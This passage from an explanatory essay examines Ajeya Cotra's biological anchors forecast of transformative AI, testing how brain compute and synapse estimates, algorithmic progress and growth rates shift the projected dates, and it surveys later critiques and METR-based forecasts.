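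Here F is the running compute, P is the number of parameters, and K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples. H, the effective horizon, is how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that answers customer-service calls can learn over a short horizon, because the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. But natural selection shaped human abilities over generations lasting many years, and a machine might need equally slow feedback to acquire some of them.

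With a horizon of 32 seconds and one example per parameter, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³² FLOP.

This agrees with the central figure for short horizons in a 2022 summary of Cotra's work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The table lists all her starting points, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight | Times the brain's FLOP/s enters |
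|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: the brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | Once |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% | Twice |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | Twice |
| Neural network, horizon of days to years | 10³⁷ | 20% | Twice |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | Once |
| Evolution: the computation of all ancestors with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | Never |

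She gave the last 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. The evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor computed about as much as a roundworm, perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s. It multiplies this by 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time and by 10¹⁶ seconds, so the estimate doesn't use any figure for the human brain.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the training. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave a median date of 2050 and a probability of about 8% that the training would be affordable before 2030.

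### A factor of five in years

Counts of neurons and synapses enter Cotra's calculation in the first step, through Carlsmith's estimate, which uses both. Cotra also used his firing rates as one reason to expect 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. She did not derive the number of parameters from a synapse count, though she observed that 3 × 10¹⁴ is slightly smaller than the number of synapses in a brain. (It is slightly larger than the 1.8 × 10¹⁴ at the low end of AI Impacts' range.)

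Since she derived the number of parameters from the running compute, a smaller estimate of the brain's compute lowers both. Leaving out the cerebellum, with compute per neuron held fixed, cuts the running compute F to 2 × 10¹⁵ and the parameter count P to 6 × 10¹³. With the same 32-second horizon, training then takes about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 25 times less than before. If the number of examples grows more slowly than the number of parameters, with α at 0.8, training compute falls by a factor of 18.

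The next table converts changes in the requirement into time. Effective compute is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and under Cotra's assumptions it grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest models has recently grown by a factor of about five a year, not counting gains from algorithms. The last column uses 10.7, the factor for recent yearly growth in effective compute given in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten.

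| Change to the brain figure | Factor | At 3.6 times a year | At 5 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the cerebellum, cost per synapse | 1.04 | 12 days | 9 days | 6 days |
| Leave out the cerebellum, cost per gram | 1.11 | 30 days | 24 days | 16 days |
| Leave out the cerebellum, cost per neuron | 5 | 1.3 years | 1 year | 8 months |
| Go from the top to the bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10,000 | 7.2 years | 5.7 years | 3.9 years |

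These times apply when the calculation uses the brain figure once, as in the lifetime anchor. They roughly double for the neural network anchors. With fivefold annual growth, leaving out the cerebellum brings forecasts from those anchors forward by up to two years, and Carlsmith's range covers more than eleven years. The range of horizons alone covers nine orders of magnitude, or about 13 years.

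The effect is small only because training compute has grown so fast. If it doubled every two years instead, making up a factor of five would take 4.6 years, and spanning Carlsmith's range would take 27. Forecasts in which spending or chip supply levels off before anyone reaches the requirement are therefore much more sensitive to the count.

### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to check against actual machines. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does

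10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

before it is fully grown. Epoch AI's summary gives 10²⁷ for this step and 10²⁸ after Cotra's adjustments. A brain would have to run at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to do 10²⁷ in the same time, so the higher figure apparently includes an allowance for machines that learn less efficiently than people. One reason to adjust upwards was that devices people build are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another was that the unadjusted anchor made it quite likely that AlphaStar, a program that played the video game *StarCraft II*, had already used enough training compute for transformative AI.

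AI training runs had passed the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, and outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. If we leave out the cerebellum and assume the same computing power for every neuron, the lifetime figure falls to 2 × 10²³, which GPT-3 exceeded. The top of Carlsmith's range gives a lifetime figure of 10²⁶, which the largest training runs had probably passed by 2025.

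GPT-4 was trained with the methods of 2023 and twenty times a lifetime's computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it could not do everything an adult can do. This is evidence against the simplest reading of the lifetime anchor, that a machine with human abilities can be trained with as much computation as a child's brain does. It does not affect Carlsmith's estimate, which covers only the computation needed to run a model.

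A newborn's brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped, and the 10²⁴ leaves out whatever computation it would take to reproduce that structure, so it would also be a mistake to infer that the brain must do more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. People and machines also use that total differently. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and does about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each word or part of a word. At a person's reading speed, this comes to around 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and far below his central estimate. But GPT-3's training text was so long that a person would need about 1,800 years to read it without a break.

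Later systems make the lifetime figure look even less like a threshold. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR puts GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. GPT-4 was already well past the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, so passing it is a poor guide to whether a system can complete tasks that take a person minutes or days.

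The tests also involve work at a computer, so they don't show how much training a machine would need to control a body as well as a person does. The case for including the cerebellum in the count is strongest for that kind of task.

### Parameters and synapses

Forecasters also compare brains and AI models by size. In 1998 Moravec counted one byte of memory for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 million megabytes in total. He put the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and noted that ordinary computers also have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that one lesson of Cotra's report was that AI models of comparable "size" to the human brain would probably appear within a decade or so.

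How a model's size compares with the brain's depends on whether the brain is measured in neurons or synapses. GPT-3 has about twice as many parameters as the brain has neurons. It has about a fortieth as many parameters as the cerebellum has synapses, and about a thousandth as many as the whole brain has, using the low end of AI Impacts' range. A model with a trillion parameters would have about 12 parameters for every neuron and one for every 180 synapses.

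Synapses are the closer match to parameters, because a parameter usually sets the strength of one connection. The match is still rough, because many synapses seem to be silent and others hold copies of the same edge detector. The number of parameters is also a weaker guide than it once was to the compute needed to run a model, since two models with equal parameter counts can need very different amounts. Cotra mentions GShard, a Google model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for any one input.

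### Different machines and better algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation in such different ways that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected new ideas to change the requirement in ways that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Astral Codex Ten compares this with aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

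Cotra did allow for the difference between brains and machines by raising the running compute tenfold. If compute grows fivefold a year, changing that factor by another factor of ten moves the neural network anchors by about three years. The objection is therefore serious if the true factor could be a million, or if nobody has grounds for any particular value. GPT-3 needed little compute to run but was trained on an enormous amount of text, which suggests that Yudkowsky was right about the difference in kind. We still can't infer from this how large the factor is for a system with all of a person's abilities.

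Alexander replies that progress since 2020 has mostly come from more computation, as Cotra assumed, and that improvements in algorithms have acted as a multiplier on it. He saw no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described, though he thinks the trend did change around 2024, with the spread of models that compute for longer before they answer. He also credits Yudkowsky with a related argument, that if the existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's either way.

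The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that Cotra's conclusion mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also noted in passing that she had little support for her rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the larger problem. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model, and she relied mainly on one study of image classifiers. The study found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less training computation than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to reach the same accuracy, which means the computation needed halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative model that does not yet exist.

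Alexander reports that algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year, while Cotra assumed about 1.3 times. He says Cotra's figure was too low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to gain, and progress at the frontier is faster. Over ten years, efficiency would grow by a factor of 14 at 1.3 times a year and by a factor of 59,000 at three times a year. These results differ by a factor of about 4,000, which is nearly as large as Carlsmith's entire range for the brain.

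Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. Other forecasters have since revised the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030. None of these changes came from a new count of the brain's cells or synapses.

A rough calculation shows why the newer growth rate matters. Suppose a developer used 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run in 2025. If algorithms had improved threefold every year since 2020, that run was equivalent to 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, slightly more than Cotra's central figure for the lifetime anchor. If this 2020-equivalent compute then grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon figure of 10³² after three and a half years and the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ after about six. This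 assumes that the growth continues and that the measured efficiency gains apply to the abilities that matter.

Alexander adds that the choice of anchor made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result. His argument for ruling out the shortest horizons is less convincing. He reasons that AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours and still aren't human-level, so a horizon of seconds must be too short. But Cotra's horizon is how long it takes to judge a change during training, while METR's is the length of the tasks a finished system can do. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word or part of a word, which Cotra would count as a very short horizon, yet the resulting systems can do tasks that take people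 hours. This suggests that short-horizon training can produce systems capable of much longer tasks, although developers now also train systems on longer tasks.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, had identified a more general fault, which was that Cotra's model was too confident because it treated the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

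### Forecasts without a brain, and brains without a date

Some recent forecasters start from the abilities of existing AI systems and don't use an estimate of the brain's computing power. AI Futures, a forecasting group, has guessed that AI could seriously accelerate its own development once systems can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the doubling time of METR's horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can handle, at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or 14 to 15 months.

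This method replaces uncertainty about the brain with uncertainty about which horizon is enough and whether test tasks resemble real work. Its advantage is that new measurements arrive every few months. A forecaster could also extrapolate AI companies' revenue, which reflects what customers will pay for, but revenue can grow because more people buy the same abilities.

Brain figures are still used to estimate how many minds a given amount of hardware could run. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain in its analysis of chip supply. Shiller counts AI systems as digital minds if they have enough observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions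 by 2050. Demand is more likely than computing power to limit the number, so a different brain figure would probably change his conclusion less than it would change the calculated supply.

The choice of neuron count affects the estimated number of brain-equivalents more than it affects date forecasts. Sachin Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* defines a brain-equivalent as 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It estimates that data centres supplied between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s for machine learning in 2024, enough for 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain would give ten times as many. Leaving out the cerebellum while keeping the FLOP/s per neuron fixed would multiply the number by another five, to between 9 and 55 million, but would move a date forecast by only a year or two.
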